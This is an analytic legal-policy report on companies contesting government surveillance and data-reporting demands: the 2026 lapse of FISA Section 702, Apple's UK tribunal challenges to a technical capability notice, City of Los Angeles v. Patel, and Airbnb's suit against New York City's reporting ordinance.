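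Goitein is right about the wording of the law. The transition rules directly address Warner's fear about immunity, though he did not discuss them in his published remarks. But the two sides were partly answering different questions. NPR found that people on all sides of the surveillance debate expected a company's challenge to fail. Gerstell was asking how much intelligence the government would miss before that happened, and a clear statute can shorten that period without eliminating it.

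### How much the Yahoo ruling settled

The Protect America Act's transition clause was less detailed than Section 702's. It provided that directives "shall remain in effect until their expiration" and that the Act's provisions would continue to govern the surveillance. Congress had not mentioned the court's power to enforce those directives, so Judge Walton had to infer it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court of Review upheld his decision without addressing this point. The precedent is therefore the reasoning of one surveillance court judge, which his colleagues would take seriously but no higher court has endorsed.

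Yahoo refused to comply in 2007, while the Act was in force, and the lapse became an issue only because the case went on for so long. The Brennan Center also describes the refusal as happening during the lapse, which is incorrect. No company is publicly known to have stopped complying *because* a surveillance statute expired, as Warner and Crawford feared companies would.

Congress's next step gives Goitein better support. In July 2008, while Yahoo's appeal was pending, Congress expressly preserved the court's jurisdiction over the old directives and backdated the change to August 2007. That may be why the Court of Review did not address the matter. Congress wrote similar protection into the rules for Section 702, which cover the points Walton had to infer, so a judge in 2026 would hardly need his ruling.

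### The price of making the government go to court

A company with doubts in June 2026 had more choices than obeying or defying the government.

| What the company does | Customers' lawsuits | Contempt | Collection meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies quietly | Immune | No risk | Continues |
| Complies and petitions the court | Immune | No risk | Continues |
| Refuses, then obeys a court order | Nothing disclosed to sue over before the order; immune after it | No risk if it obeys promptly | Stops until the ruling |
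| Refuses and defies the order | Nothing disclosed to sue over | Fine set by the court | Stops until the company gives in |

The $250,000 a day that Goitein and the Brennan Center mention would apply only to the last of these. The government proposed that rate for Yahoo in 2008. If a company had refused on 13 June, the government had moved to compel the same day, and the judge had taken the full 30 days, a company that held out from 13 July until 17 March would have owed about $62 million at the flat rate. Alphabet could afford that, but not a fine that doubled every week, which the government had requested in Yahoo's case.

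Refusing until a judge ruled would have been much cheaper. The company would have paid its lawyers and perhaps annoyed an important customer, while the government would have gone without the company's data for up to a month. Goitein thought the court would act quickly because it had considered the question before, but a judge can extend the 30 days for good cause. Gerstell had this course in mind, and the warning about fines is not a strong argument against it. A better objection is that the company would gain little, since it could get a judge's opinion by petitioning while continuing to comply, as a telephone carrier had done in 2014.

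If a company refused to comply after about 15 February 2027, its directive might expire before the judge had to rule. The court could still finish the case, because title VII applies until final judgment, but it would have no future surveillance left to compel. The government would presumably ask for a faster ruling.

### What providers did after June

Five days after the lapse, Warner said telecommunications companies were "so far" still allowing the surveillance on their networks. Verizon and AT&T declined to comment to Reilly and Tiron, and Alphabet and T-Mobile did not respond. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reported on 4 December that collection had not stopped.

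No refusal, petition or motion to compel arising from the lapse is publicly known. This is weaker evidence of compliance than it would be in an ordinary court, since the 2014 refusal stayed secret for three years. A company's transparency report would not settle the matter either. The U.S. Code lets a company under a gag publish certain information about the directives it receives, but a count of directives does not show whether the company resisted one. Continued compliance is still by far the most likely explanation, because it carried the least legal risk and companies had mostly complied even when the law was less clear.

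The possibility that companies would refuse to comply was still part of the case for renewal in June, but it was not decisive. Warner himself opposed the extension because of Pulte, so he evidently thought the risk was worth taking. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said members of Congress would not have gone home if they had believed the threat. In 2024, the companies' warnings came shortly before Congress reached a deal, but Warner's account does not show that the warnings caused it, and he did not name the companies.

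If such a threat has influence, it pushes Congress towards renewing the surveillance. Yahoo had objected on its customers' behalf, but the companies Warner described wanted legal immunity for helping. Congress could satisfy them completely by renewing that immunity, without adding any protection for the people whose messages they handed over.

### The defence bill and the March deadline

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms and were likely to demand changes to Section 702, which gave its supporters a reason to hurry. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan by Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before the old Congress ended. Representative Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted to act before then. If Congress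 waited until early 2027, he said, "it's going to be a very different 702".

The Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the Director of the CIA wrote to Congress in November that delay would endanger lives at home and troops abroad. The government also says that more than 60 per cent of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme. That figure is good evidence that officials use Section 702 heavily, but not that the lapse had harmed their work, because collection was still running.

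On 12 November, more than 25 civil society groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected to adding the renewal to the defence bill while negotiators from the two chambers were settling it. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* (2026) reported that they asked Congress to keep the renewal out of any must-pass bill. They wanted a proper debate and a warrant requirement. The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Supporters can cite the overall drop as evidence that the FBI's internal rules work, but it does not address the groups' objection that the FBI still approves its own searches.

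On 18 November negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include Section 702, and Congress had passed no renewal by early December. If the bill leaves it out, the new Congress will have about ten weeks before the Brennan Center's date of 17 March. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* mentions a fresh certification as another possibility, but the Congressional Research Service reads the law as ending the government's power to run the programme once the existing approval expires. The government would then generally have to return to FISA's original method, which requires a separate order for each target based on probable cause. Section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025, about two hundred times the number of individual surveillance applications the court received in 2011. Many of those targets would probably not meet the probable-cause standard.

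Two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, had already suggested in June that the administration draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Such an order could specify what agencies should collect, but it could not by itself restore the directives or the immunity attached to them. A company that kept handing over messages after its directive expired would face the legal risk that Warner had described prematurely, and its lawyers would have good reason to tell it to stop.

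## Apple and other companies against UK technical capability notices

The companies in the American cases could already read or copy what the government wanted. British ministers can go further by issuing a technical capability notice, which orders a company to keep or build the ability to carry out warrants it might receive later. A company that has designed a service so that it cannot read its customers' data may have to change the design.

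Apple stores iPhone owners' backups, photos and notes in encrypted form on its iCloud servers, and normally it holds the keys. Customers who turn on an optional setting, Advanced Data Protection, keep the keys to most of this data on their own devices, so Apple cannot unlock it even with a valid warrant. Early in 2025 newspapers reported that the Home Secretary had served Apple with a notice aimed at this setting. Apple has since brought two claims against the government. In November 2026 a tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice, but has not yet decided whether it is lawful.

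### From the minister's decision to the Tribunal

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a Secretary of State decides whether to give a notice. The minister must first consult the company and consider the likely benefits, the number of users affected, the technical feasibility and the cost. The minister can give the notice only after concluding that it is necessary to ensure the company can provide the help a warrant may later require, and that the notice's requirements are proportionate to that aim. Because this test concerns the need for the capability, the minister does not have to name a suspect or point to a failed investigation.

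A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must approve the minister's decision before the company receives the notice. Section 702 directives did not need a judge's approval. The Commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions on necessity and proportionality under judicial review standards, which test whether the decision was lawful and properly reasoned, not whether the judge would have made the same one. The company has no right to address the Commissioner at this stage.

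Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, stress that a notice does not itself authorise surveillance. Officials still need a warrant to demand anyone's data. The notice ensures that the company can comply, and it can require the company to have the ability to remove encryption the company has applied. The company must not reveal the notice's existence or contents without the minister's permission.

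A company that objects can ask the minister for a review. The minister must then consult the Technical Advisory Board and a Judicial Commissioner. The Board, whose members include representatives of the companies and of the agencies that use warrants, considers the technical demands and the cost. The Commissioner considers whether the notice is proportionate. Both must give the company a chance to present evidence. The minister may then withdraw the notice, or change or confirm it with the approval of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the Judicial Commissioners.

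The obvious weakness is that ministers review their own decisions. But the company does not have to comply with the disputed part until the review is over, which makes this a fuller form of pre-compliance review than Yahoo had. It is unclear how often companies have used it. A company that may not disclose that it has received a notice cannot announce that it is contesting one, so even a successful review would normally leave no public trace.

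A company's last resort is the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a specialist court that hears complaints about surveillance and the intelligence agencies. A company that ignored a notice would risk an injunction from an ordinary civil court ordering it to comply.

### What Parliament changed in 2024

Under the 2016 Act, a company could keep changing its services while a review was pending. The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 bars the company from making changes to the services concerned during a review if they would reduce its ability to help with warrants. For example, if a company received a notice about its photo storage in January and had planned to give customers sole control of the encryption keys in March, it would have to postpone the launch until the review ended. It could still remove encryption during the review, since that would make helping easier.

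The 2024 Act also lets a minister require selected companies to tell the government in advance about changes of this kind, even if they have received no technical capability notice. In the companies' favour, notices now lapse after two years unless the minister renews them.

Apple called the bill an "unprecedented overreach" in January 2024 and warned that Britain could secretly veto new protections for users everywhere. The industry association techUK objected that a freeze with no time limit would let ministers block a product change indefinitely by taking a long time over the review. Ministers responded by adding a power to set a deadline for reviews. They denied seeking a veto and said they wanted to preserve access they already had.

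The freeze has a sensible purpose, because without it a company could defeat a notice by redesigning its service before the review ended. But it can harm people outside Britain as well as inside it, because a company that sells one product worldwide may have to delay a security improvement everywhere unless it builds a separate British version. The deadline limits the delay only for a company that wins the review, since a company that loses still isn't free to launch the improvement.

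### A notice that Apple could not mention

*The Washington Post* reported on 7 February 2025 that Apple had received a notice in January. *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh and Johnson, 2025) summarises the article as describing a demand for a blanket ability to view fully encrypted material, with no known precedent in a major democracy. The article's sources included a former White House security adviser and a consultant who advised the United States on encryption. Apple, which was under the secrecy duty if the report was true, declined to comment.

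Later that month Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain and said it would give existing users time to turn the setting off themselves. Customers in other countries kept the feature. Apple also brought a claim before the Tribunal, which the *Financial Times* reported on 4 March.

On 28 February the Home Office asked for an order keeping secret what the judges called the "bare details" of the claim: the fact of the case, its subject and the parties' names. The judges granted the order temporarily, because revealing the details before they heard the argument would have defeated the application's purpose. But they planned to publish a notice that a hearing would take place on 14 March, giving the case number and the judges' names. The Home Office asked them not to publish the notice, and they refused, calling an entirely secret hearing "a truly extraordinary step".

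The BBC and nine other media organisations, the news agency PA Media, three campaign groups and five members of the US Congress responded to the notice of the hearing by writing to the Tribunal to oppose secrecy. The judges could not let any of them attend without revealing what the case was about. Instead, they asked Paul Skinner, a barrister acting as counsel to the Tribunal, to argue from the outsiders' point of view.

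On 7 April the judges rejected the Home Office's application, although they held that they had to accept the minister's conclusion about the danger unless it was irrational or otherwise legally flawed. Their reasons are in a private judgment, so other companies cannot learn much from them. Still, the public learned of Apple's claim within about two months of the first press report, whereas Yahoo waited five years for permission to say that it had fought.

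### Claimants who had received no notice

On 13 March, the day before the hearing, the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty, along with two individuals, filed their own claim. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* describes it as a challenge to the lawfulness, necessity and secrecy of the whole system of notices.

American courts would probably have turned the groups away, as the Supreme Court turned away the plaintiffs in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*. The British Tribunal is easier to reach because Parliament created it partly to hear people who suspect secret surveillance but cannot prove it. In a 2016 case brought by Human Rights Watch, the Tribunal held that claimants had to show only that their personal situation put them potentially at risk of surveillance. The groups were also challenging the rules, which are public, so much of their argument did not depend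 on what the notice to Apple contained.

The groups' claim proved more important than it first appeared because it was the only publicly known challenge to the notices for nine months, after Apple's first claim ended in October 2025 and before Apple brought another in July 2026. Under Section 702, by contrast, a challenge normally ends if the provider gives up.

On 23 July 2025 the Tribunal told the government to agree a set of "assumed facts" with Apple, which would be the basis for a seven-day hearing of both claims early in 2026. The method dates from earlier surveillance cases. The judges take a hypothetical situation, such as a minister ordering a company to keep the ability to decrypt its customers' backups, and hear argument in public about whether the law would allow it. They then apply their answer to the real facts in a closed hearing, so nobody has to confirm in public that the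 hypothetical situation exists.

Without this method, the Tribunal would have had to hear far more of the case in secret. It works well for questions such as whether a statute covers storage abroad, but badly for proportionality, which depends on how many people a notice affects, how much security they lose and how much crime the police could solve as a result. Privacy International also complained, in *Our case against UK Government's secret surveillance orders*, that it had to "sustain the fiction" that the order did not exist.

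WhatsApp applied to intervene, which would have let it present arguments without being a party to the case, but the Tribunal refused. WhatsApp encrypts messages from one user's device to another's, so a ruling that ministers can regulate a company's security features could affect it as much as Apple. Privacy International and Liberty could make some of the same legal points, but neither runs an encrypted service for a very large number of people, and evidence about how such a service works would have been useful.

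The judges also declined to consider at that stage whether the government could keep refusing to confirm the notice. According to Computer Weekly's *WhatsApp is refused right to intervene in Apple legal action*, they thought the argument would delay Apple's case. Apple's case collapsed within three months, and the Tribunal heard the argument in September 2026.

### Pressure from Washington and a second notice

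The US government had objected from the start. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, wrote in February 2025 that a British "backdoor" into Americans' data would be a "clear and egregious violation" of their privacy and would expose them to hackers. After meeting the British Prime Minister, President Trump said he had told the British they could not do this, and compared it to what one hears about China.

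The United States had a legal interest as well as a political one. The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* explains that the first demand reportedly covered American citizens' data, but that data-sharing rules between the two countries forbid each from intentionally targeting the other's citizens. The Home Office could say that it had not broken those rules, because a notice gives officials the ability to access data without itself targeting anyone. But officials who never meant to target Americans would have little use for the ability to read their backups, except where a suspect's nationality was unknown.

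In July a British official told the *Financial Times* that the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down". On 19 August Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' encrypted data. On 1 October the newspaper reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, covering only "British users". Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* points out that this phrase could mean citizens, residents or anyone in the country. Two senior British government figures told the newspaper that Washington was no longer pressing for withdrawal.

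Apple's first claim ended that month because of what the Tribunal called a change of circumstances. Keenan and Basri infer that the government had replaced or substantially modified the first notice under American pressure. If so, the notice Apple was challenging had been withdrawn or changed before the Tribunal could rule on the law. A government that expects to lose can replace or modify a notice deliberately to avoid a ruling, although no public evidence shows that the Home Office did so.

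Apple brought its second claim in July 2026, about ten months after the second notice, and the press reported it in early August. The gap would have left time for a review by the minister, the Technical Advisory Board and a Judicial Commissioner, but neither side has said whether one took place.

### The Tribunal confirms the notice

By then the groups' claim was due for a full hearing in December 2026. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the three judges now in charge of both claims, record that the parties agreed this was no longer practical and were aiming for the first half of 2027. The parties still disputed how much of that hearing the public could attend, which depended on whether the government could still refuse to confirm that the notice existed.

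On 17 September the judges heard this argument in three parts. Everybody attended the first, the campaign groups had to leave for the second, and Apple also had to leave for the third, when the government could present its most secret evidence. Jason Beer, counsel to the Tribunal, stayed throughout and argued for whoever was absent. Apple therefore faced the same handicap as Yahoo, except that someone who had seen the secret evidence argued in its interest.

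The government relied on its policy of neither confirming nor denying. If officials denied false reports and stayed silent about true ones, their silence would reveal which reports were true, so they have to say nothing in every case. The Home Office's witness stated that ministers and officials had consistently followed this practice.

The judges did not accept this. *The Times* and the *Financial Times* had both cited government sources, and the judges inferred that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised the briefings. The Home Office replied that it had investigated the leaks and found no government source, but Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) notes that the department gave the judges no details of the investigation. The Home Office had also produced no assessment showing that the disclosures ordered in April 2025 had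 done any harm, even though seventeen months had passed.

The government had made another exception to its policy. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Warren Davidson told the Tribunal that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the US Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress. Ministers were therefore choosing which outsiders could know about the notice. This may have been good diplomacy, but it left out the American politicians who were criticising the notice most openly.

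On 19 November the judges ruled that the government had failed to show that confirming the notice would damage national security, and they themselves stated that Apple had received one. They wrote that "anyone with even a passing interest in this topic" already knew. *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges also said one could find this out by asking Google's chatbot.

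The judges kept the rule that courts should normally defer to ministers on national security. But they relied on a 2025 High Court decision, made after MI5 had given courts false evidence about an informant, which held that this deference depends on confidence in how officials prepared their assessment. A party that relies on the policy must also tell the court about any arguable departure from it. These rules are useful to other companies because a company can test how officials reached a conclusion without knowing the secrets behind it.

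Keenan and Basri call this the first time that a court or tribunal has publicly confirmed a technical capability notice against the government's wishes. But Apple won largely because other people had already talked about its notice. The ruling would help a company much less if its notice had never appeared in the press, because the company must keep the notice secret and would have no briefings to cite. The content of Apple's notice also remains secret. The judges agreed that publishing all the evidence would harm national security, and they will decide which details to release after the two sides have exchanged the evidence.

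### The Home Office's case

Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK tribunal to hold 2026 hearing on challenges to secret order* reports that the Home Office says it needs access to encrypted iCloud data to fight terrorism and child abuse. Under Advanced Data Protection, Apple cannot read customers' stored photographs, so it cannot check them for known images of child abuse. Any check would have to happen on the customer's device before encryption. Apple proposed such a system in 2021, met heavy criticism and shelved it the following year.

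*UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes at length the government's fullest public defence of the notice, which a spokesperson gave after the November ruling. The spokesperson said that a judge can authorise the police to enter a criminal's home or open a parcel, and that "the online world is no different". The spokesperson also said that the government never has direct access to a company's systems, and that Apple had lawfully helped the police and intelligence agencies for years and the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". Such matters, the spokesperson argued, should be decided by elected governments and independent judges rather than the "boardrooms of technology companies".

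Much of this is right. Most iCloud customers never turned on the optional setting, and Apple has always been able to unlock most of their backups in response to a warrant, which few people regarded as a scandal. If a company can end such access by changing its product, it is in effect deciding how far warrants reach. Two senior technical specialists at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, also argued in 2018 that the alternative to an orderly system of access is to hack suspects' devices. Agencies that do this need to keep software flaws secret, although everyone would be safer if the manufacturer knew about them and fixed them.

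The comparison with a house search is weaker. Police with a warrant enter one house and leave the neighbours' locks intact, whereas a notice changes what the company can unlock for every customer it covers, including the vast majority who will never be investigated. The need for a separate warrant limits what the British authorities may read, but it does not constrain a thief who steals Apple's keys or a foreign government that demands the same ability.

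The point about boardrooms also fits poorly with the secrecy. Parliament debated the power in public in 2016 and 2024, but a minister decided in private to use it against a widely sold security feature, and then asked judges to hide the fact that anyone had objected. In Privacy International's *Win! Tribunal orders UK Government to come clean about secret order*, the group's legal director, Caroline Wilson Palow, said that a government wanting to ban a form of digital security "should be upfront about that". Someone who accepts the Home Office's case for access can still agree with her.

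### Apple's five grounds

Apple challenges the notice on five grounds. The first is whether the power extends to interception outside the United Kingdom, and the second is whether ministers can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. According to Stanciuc, the Tribunal can decide both entirely in public, presumably because they concern the meaning of the Act. KBY Technologies' *Tribunal Rules Apple Notice Cannot Stay Secret* (2026) reports that another ground is whether the minister consulted Apple properly. A further ground is whether the notice interferes disproportionately with rights under the European Convention on Human Rights.

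The second ground looks the most important for other companies. The 2016 Act lets a notice cover the removal of electronic protection applied by or on behalf of an operator. Apple could argue that this includes encryption to which it holds the key, but not encryption that only the customer can unlock. On that view, Parliament gave ministers power over how a company responds to warrants, not over how it designs its products. The Home Office could reply that Apple wrote the encryption software, so Apple applied the protection wherever the key is kept. It could add that a duty to *maintain* a capability would mean little if a company could remove the capability by redesigning its product. Both readings are plausible. Apple's argument resembles the one that won for the unnamed American provider in 2022, and it carries the same risk that the legislature will respond by widening the law.

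The 2016 Act expressly allows a minister to give a notice to a company abroad and to require action abroad. Apple therefore cannot win a challenge to the Act's territorial reach just because its headquarters are in California. If the second notice is in fact confined to British users, the territorial objection may also matter less than it did in early 2025.

Apple's broader objection is about safety. In September 2025 its British support page said that it had never built "a backdoor or master key" and never would. Campaigners add that a weakness created for one government will attract others. This argument is strongest against secret access to accounts whose owners believe that nobody else has the key. It is weaker against openly switching the setting off, because those customers then have the same protection as the majority who never turned it on. Without the text of the notice, outsiders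 cannot tell which of the two the Home Office required, or whether it would accept either.

Proportionality will be the hardest ground for outsiders to judge. Liberty (2026) cites an estimate that about 40 million people in Britain use iCloud, but the number affected, meaning those who had turned on the optional setting or would have, must be much smaller. The government has not published how many investigations the setting has obstructed. The judges may see figures for both that are not made public.

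### What moved the government, and how far

Apple's litigation has so far made more information public but has not limited the government's power to issue notices. In the roughly 21 months from Apple's first claim in early 2025 to early December 2026, the Tribunal did not rule on whether a notice was lawful. It refused to keep the case secret, confirmed that the notice existed and allowed for much of the 2027 hearing to be held in public. The prospect of a trial may have given ministers an extra reason to replace the first notice, but American pressure was growing at the same time, and the two effects cannot be separated. Ministers could also withdraw the second notice before the hearing. Apple's claim might then end as its first one did, though the campaign groups could continue to challenge the system as a whole.

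Withdrawing Advanced Data Protection worked faster and required nobody's permission. It let Apple avoid building a secret way into accounts that it had told customers it could not open. It also alerted the public that something had happened, even though Apple could not discuss the notice. But for accounts without the setting, Apple keeps the keys, so it can hand over data in response to a warrant. Martin concludes that Apple appears to have effectively complied. American officials with the right legal order could obtain the same data.

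This makes withdrawing a security setting an odd form of protest. Pulling an entire service, such as messaging or video calls, annoys millions of voters and gives the government no new data. Apple had said before 2025 that it would sooner withdraw services from Britain than weaken their security, and a threat on that scale might worry a minister. When a company withdraws only the security setting, its customers stay and the government gets access to their data. Apple's withdrawal did not meet the worldwide demand that the press had reported, so it gave the Home Office only part of what it apparently wanted. If the second notice covers only British users, little of the demand may be left unmet, apart from the accounts of people who turned the setting on before February 2025. Apple had still not given them a deadline for turning it off when the Tribunal ruled.

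Pressure from Washington seems to have achieved the only change in the demand itself, which narrowed from users everywhere to users in Britain. Nothing Apple or the campaign groups did in court had a comparable effect. But Gabbard had spoken of Americans' data and civil liberties, and the United States reportedly stopped pressing once the new notice left its citizens out. Users in countries such as France and India benefited by luck. The demand still covered British users, and according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), those who had not already turned on Advanced Data Protection still could not do so on 21 November.

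## Hotels, Airbnb and telecom operators against standing duties to hand over customer records

A standing duty is a published rule that requires every business of a certain kind to keep records or hand them over, whether or not officials suspect anyone. A surveillance directive, by contrast, goes to one company, usually in secret, and concerns accounts that officials choose. Compute reporting would most likely be a standing duty, so its closest precedents are cases in which hotels, home-sharing platforms and telecom operators challenged such rules.

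A published rule is in some ways easier to challenge than a directive. A business can read it before it takes effect and sue openly alongside its trade association, and a win can help the whole industry. But a company that receives a directive can argue that officials have no good reason to want a particular account, whereas a rule that covers every customer never requires officials to give a reason for any of them. The bulk call-records orders were as broad as a standing duty and as secret as a directive, and they ran for years before a customer or carrier contested them.

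### The motel owner's own records

Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, car, room, dates of stay, rate and method of payment, and to keep the record on the premises for 90 days. Guests who paid cash, arrived without a reservation or stayed less than 12 hours had to show identification. Hotels had to show their registers to any police officer who asked. Refusing was a misdemeanour punishable by up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. A group of motel owners and a lodging association sued in 2003, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four in *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015).

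The motels first had to show that a police inspection of their guest registers counted as a search of the motels' own property. The trial judge ruled for the city because she thought the owners had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the registers. In 2013 the full Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit disagreed. It held that the register was the hotel's private property and that the hotel had a right to keep others from looking through it, so an inspection without the hotel's consent was a search under the Fourth Amendment. The Supreme Court affirmed and focused on whether such searches were reasonable.

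This gave businesses a way around two obstacles. Under the third-party doctrine, a guest probably has no claim over details he gave the front desk. And in *California Bankers* the Supreme Court had refused to let banks rely on their customers' rights to challenge a reporting duty. The motel owners could rely on their own rights instead, though those rights are narrower than they sound. One of the Ninth Circuit's dissenting judges agreed that the inspections were searches but thought the hotels had only a weak interest in the registers' contents. A hotel does have much less to lose from an inspection than a guest who is hiding from someone.

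### A chance to object before arrest

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the majority, found the ordinance unconstitutional because it gave hotels no opportunity for pre-compliance review, in which a neutral decision-maker reviews a demand before the owner faces a penalty for refusing it. Police could arrest an owner on the spot for refusing, so owners could challenge a demand only by risking jail.

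The city could meet this requirement easily. An officer in the field could fill in an administrative subpoena, usually a simple form, without probable cause to believe the hotel had broken a rule. A hotel that suspected harassment could ask an administrative law judge to quash the subpoena, and an officer who feared tampering could guard the register until the hearing. Review would happen only when a hotel objected, which Sotomayor expected to be rare. The procedure was not unusual, since the Justice Department had counted about 335 federal subpoena powers of this general kind in 2002. Stanford Law School's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) describes a larger loss for the city, arguing that the ordinance worked partly because hotels and guests knew police could look at any time, and that the Court had taken that tool away.

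The duty to keep a register remained in force because the motels had not challenged it. Police could still inspect with the owner's consent, in an emergency, or with a warrant obtained without telling the hotel. In the Los Angeles Times' *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections* (2015), City Attorney Mike Feuer called the ruling narrow and said the city could write a new ordinance that complied with it.

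Justice Samuel Alito objected that the Court should not strike down a rule that was lawful in some uses. He gave five examples, including a small motel that leaves its register open on the front desk, and a hotel whose owner consents to a search while a dishonest employee hides the book. Sotomayor replied that a court should count only the searches the ordinance itself authorises, and that police don't need the ordinance if they have a warrant, consent or an emergency. Alito's best answer was that a warrant lets officers search for a register but may not oblige the clerk to say where it is, so the ordinance could still add something. That seems a small reason to keep a rule ordinarily used for on-demand inspections.

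### The exception for closely regulated industries

The city also argued that hotels were a "closely regulated" industry, whose owners accept a reduced expectation of privacy when they enter the business. Inspectors may search such a business without a warrant if the government has a substantial interest, surprise inspections are necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the scheme is certain and regular enough to substitute for a warrant.

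Sotomayor noted that in 45 years the Court had put only four industries in this category: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. Hotels were not intrinsically dangerous, and the licences, taxes and hygiene rules they faced did not amount to a comprehensive scheme. She added that the ordinance would fail even if the exception applied, because a subpoena procedure would serve the city's purpose and nothing limited which hotels the police could choose or how often they could return.

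Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by two colleagues, would have applied the exception. He pointed out that innkeepers had carried special legal duties for centuries, and that a Massachusetts code of 1788 let officers search public houses every Sabbath without a warrant. Cities in at least 41 states had ordinances like the one in Los Angeles. He also thought inspections had to be unannounced to work. Traffickers avoid motels that demand identification, he reasoned, and a motel owner who profits from them will demand it only if an officer might walk in at any moment. An owner who can insist on a hearing first has time to invent entries. Scalia called the idea that police could guard the register until the hearing "equal parts 1984 and Alice in Wonderland", because it would protect a hotel from a brief inspection of its register by letting the police seize it.

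The joke is fair, but the majority had a better alternative, a warrant obtained without notice, which preserves surprise and still requires a judge's approval. Scalia's point about junkyards is harder to answer. The Court had classed them as closely regulated because of licensing, inventory and permit rules that look thinner than the rules for hotels. The majority's account therefore depends heavily on danger, and a junkyard is not obviously more dangerous than a motel. Little, in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, says the decision appears to restrict the exception more generally. A government defending inspections of a new industry would find it difficult to rely on history, and would probably have to argue that the industry was inherently dangerous.

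### Every Airbnb host, every month

New York State bars most apartment lets of under 30 days unless a permanent resident stays in the home. In 2018 New York City passed an ordinance to help it find the people who broke this law. Each month, every booking service would have to report seven kinds of information about each short-term rental:

- the address of the property
- the host's full name, address, phone number, email and profile
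- the name, number and web address of the listing
- whether the let was for a whole home or part of one
- the number of nights
- the fees that the platform received
- the rent it passed to the host, with details of the host's account

Airbnb and its rival HomeAway sued before New York City's ordinance took effect. They had good commercial reasons to sue. Fortune's *Airbnb Wins Preliminary Ruling Blocking NYC Demand for Data* (2019) reported that the rule threatened to halve Airbnb's bookings in the city. Judge Paul Engelmayer blocked the ordinance on 3 January 2019 while the case continued.

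In *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of N.Y*, Engelmayer (2019) found that the Fourth Amendment applied even though nobody would enter Airbnb's offices and the demand came from a legislature. Courts had long treated a compulsory demand for business papers as a search or seizure, and *Patel* also concerned an ordinance. The platforms also had sound reasons to keep the records private, because competitors could exploit them and customers might leave if the platforms handed them over.

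The city replied that the platforms had given up any privacy interest by warning users that they might disclose data to the authorities. Engelmayer said this confused the hosts' rights with the platforms'. Under the third-party doctrine, such a warning might weaken a host's claim, but it did not affect the platform's. According to Data Protection Report (2019), the law probably infringed the companies' privacy rights and not their users'. The platforms therefore had a stronger constitutional claim to keep the hosts' details private than the hosts did, and the hosts were protected only as long as Airbnb wanted to fight.

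Engelmayer then asked whether the demand was reasonable. He acknowledged that no inspector would visit and that the ordinance specified the data precisely, so officials could not target a company at random. But he called the scale "breathtaking". In 2016 the ordinance would have covered more than 700,000 Airbnb bookings in New York. It had no end date and did not require any reason to suspect a listing, a host or a building. He compared each monthly report to a subpoena for nearly everything the platform knew about its New York hosts, which no court would have called limited in scope.

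The city said the data would make enforcement more efficient. Engelmayer asked how it had used its existing powers. It had issued 15 subpoenas, ten to Airbnb and five to HomeAway. Having made so few targeted demands, the city could hardly say that they had failed. Engelmayer also worried that, on the city's reasoning, it could make every medical provider hand over all its patient records each month to help find billing fraud, or make card companies report every restaurant payment to help find unpaid tax.

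The ordinance also lacked pre-compliance review. The city argued that the lawsuit itself was enough, since a judge was examining the rule before anyone had to obey it. Engelmayer disagreed because a ruling on the ordinance as written would not give a platform a way to argue later that a particular month's demand was excessive for its own business. A platform that withheld records could face a penalty for each listing of $1,500 or the past year's fees from it, whichever was greater. At the hearing, the city's lawyer first said that each booking would count separately. After the judge calculated that Airbnb would have owed more than $1 billion for 2016 on that basis, the lawyer said instead that there would be one fine per apartment per month.

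Two other arguments did not persuade him. The first was that the ordinance conflicted with the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers may tell the government about their customers. The Act allows disclosure with consent, and the ordinance told platforms to obtain it, which they could do just by warning hosts that using the site counted as consent. Airbnb already imposed similar terms, so it could not easily call them coercive. He was also not inclined to accept the second argument, that the warning violated the platforms' freedom of speech.

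The judge made this preliminary ruling before the two sides had exchanged evidence, and he found only that the platforms would probably win.

### What New York got in the end

The city kept using subpoenas, and these targeted demands could evidently produce a good deal of information. In May 2019, a judge ordered Airbnb to comply with several subpoenas for details of dozens of hosts and hundreds of guests in over a dozen buildings, according to Engadget's *Airbnb agrees to share data for over 17,000 NYC listings* (2019). Airbnb separately agreed to hand over partly anonymised data on more than 17,000 listings.

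New York City and Airbnb settled in 2020. Airbnb agreed to drop its suit if the city narrowed the law (New York City Mayor's Office, *City of New York and Airbnb Reach Settlement Agreement*), and the city did so that summer (New York City Council, *Local Law No. 64*, 2020).

| | 2018 ordinance | 2020 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Monthly | Quarterly, or less often |
| Listings covered | Every short-term rental | Whole homes, or lets for three or more guests |
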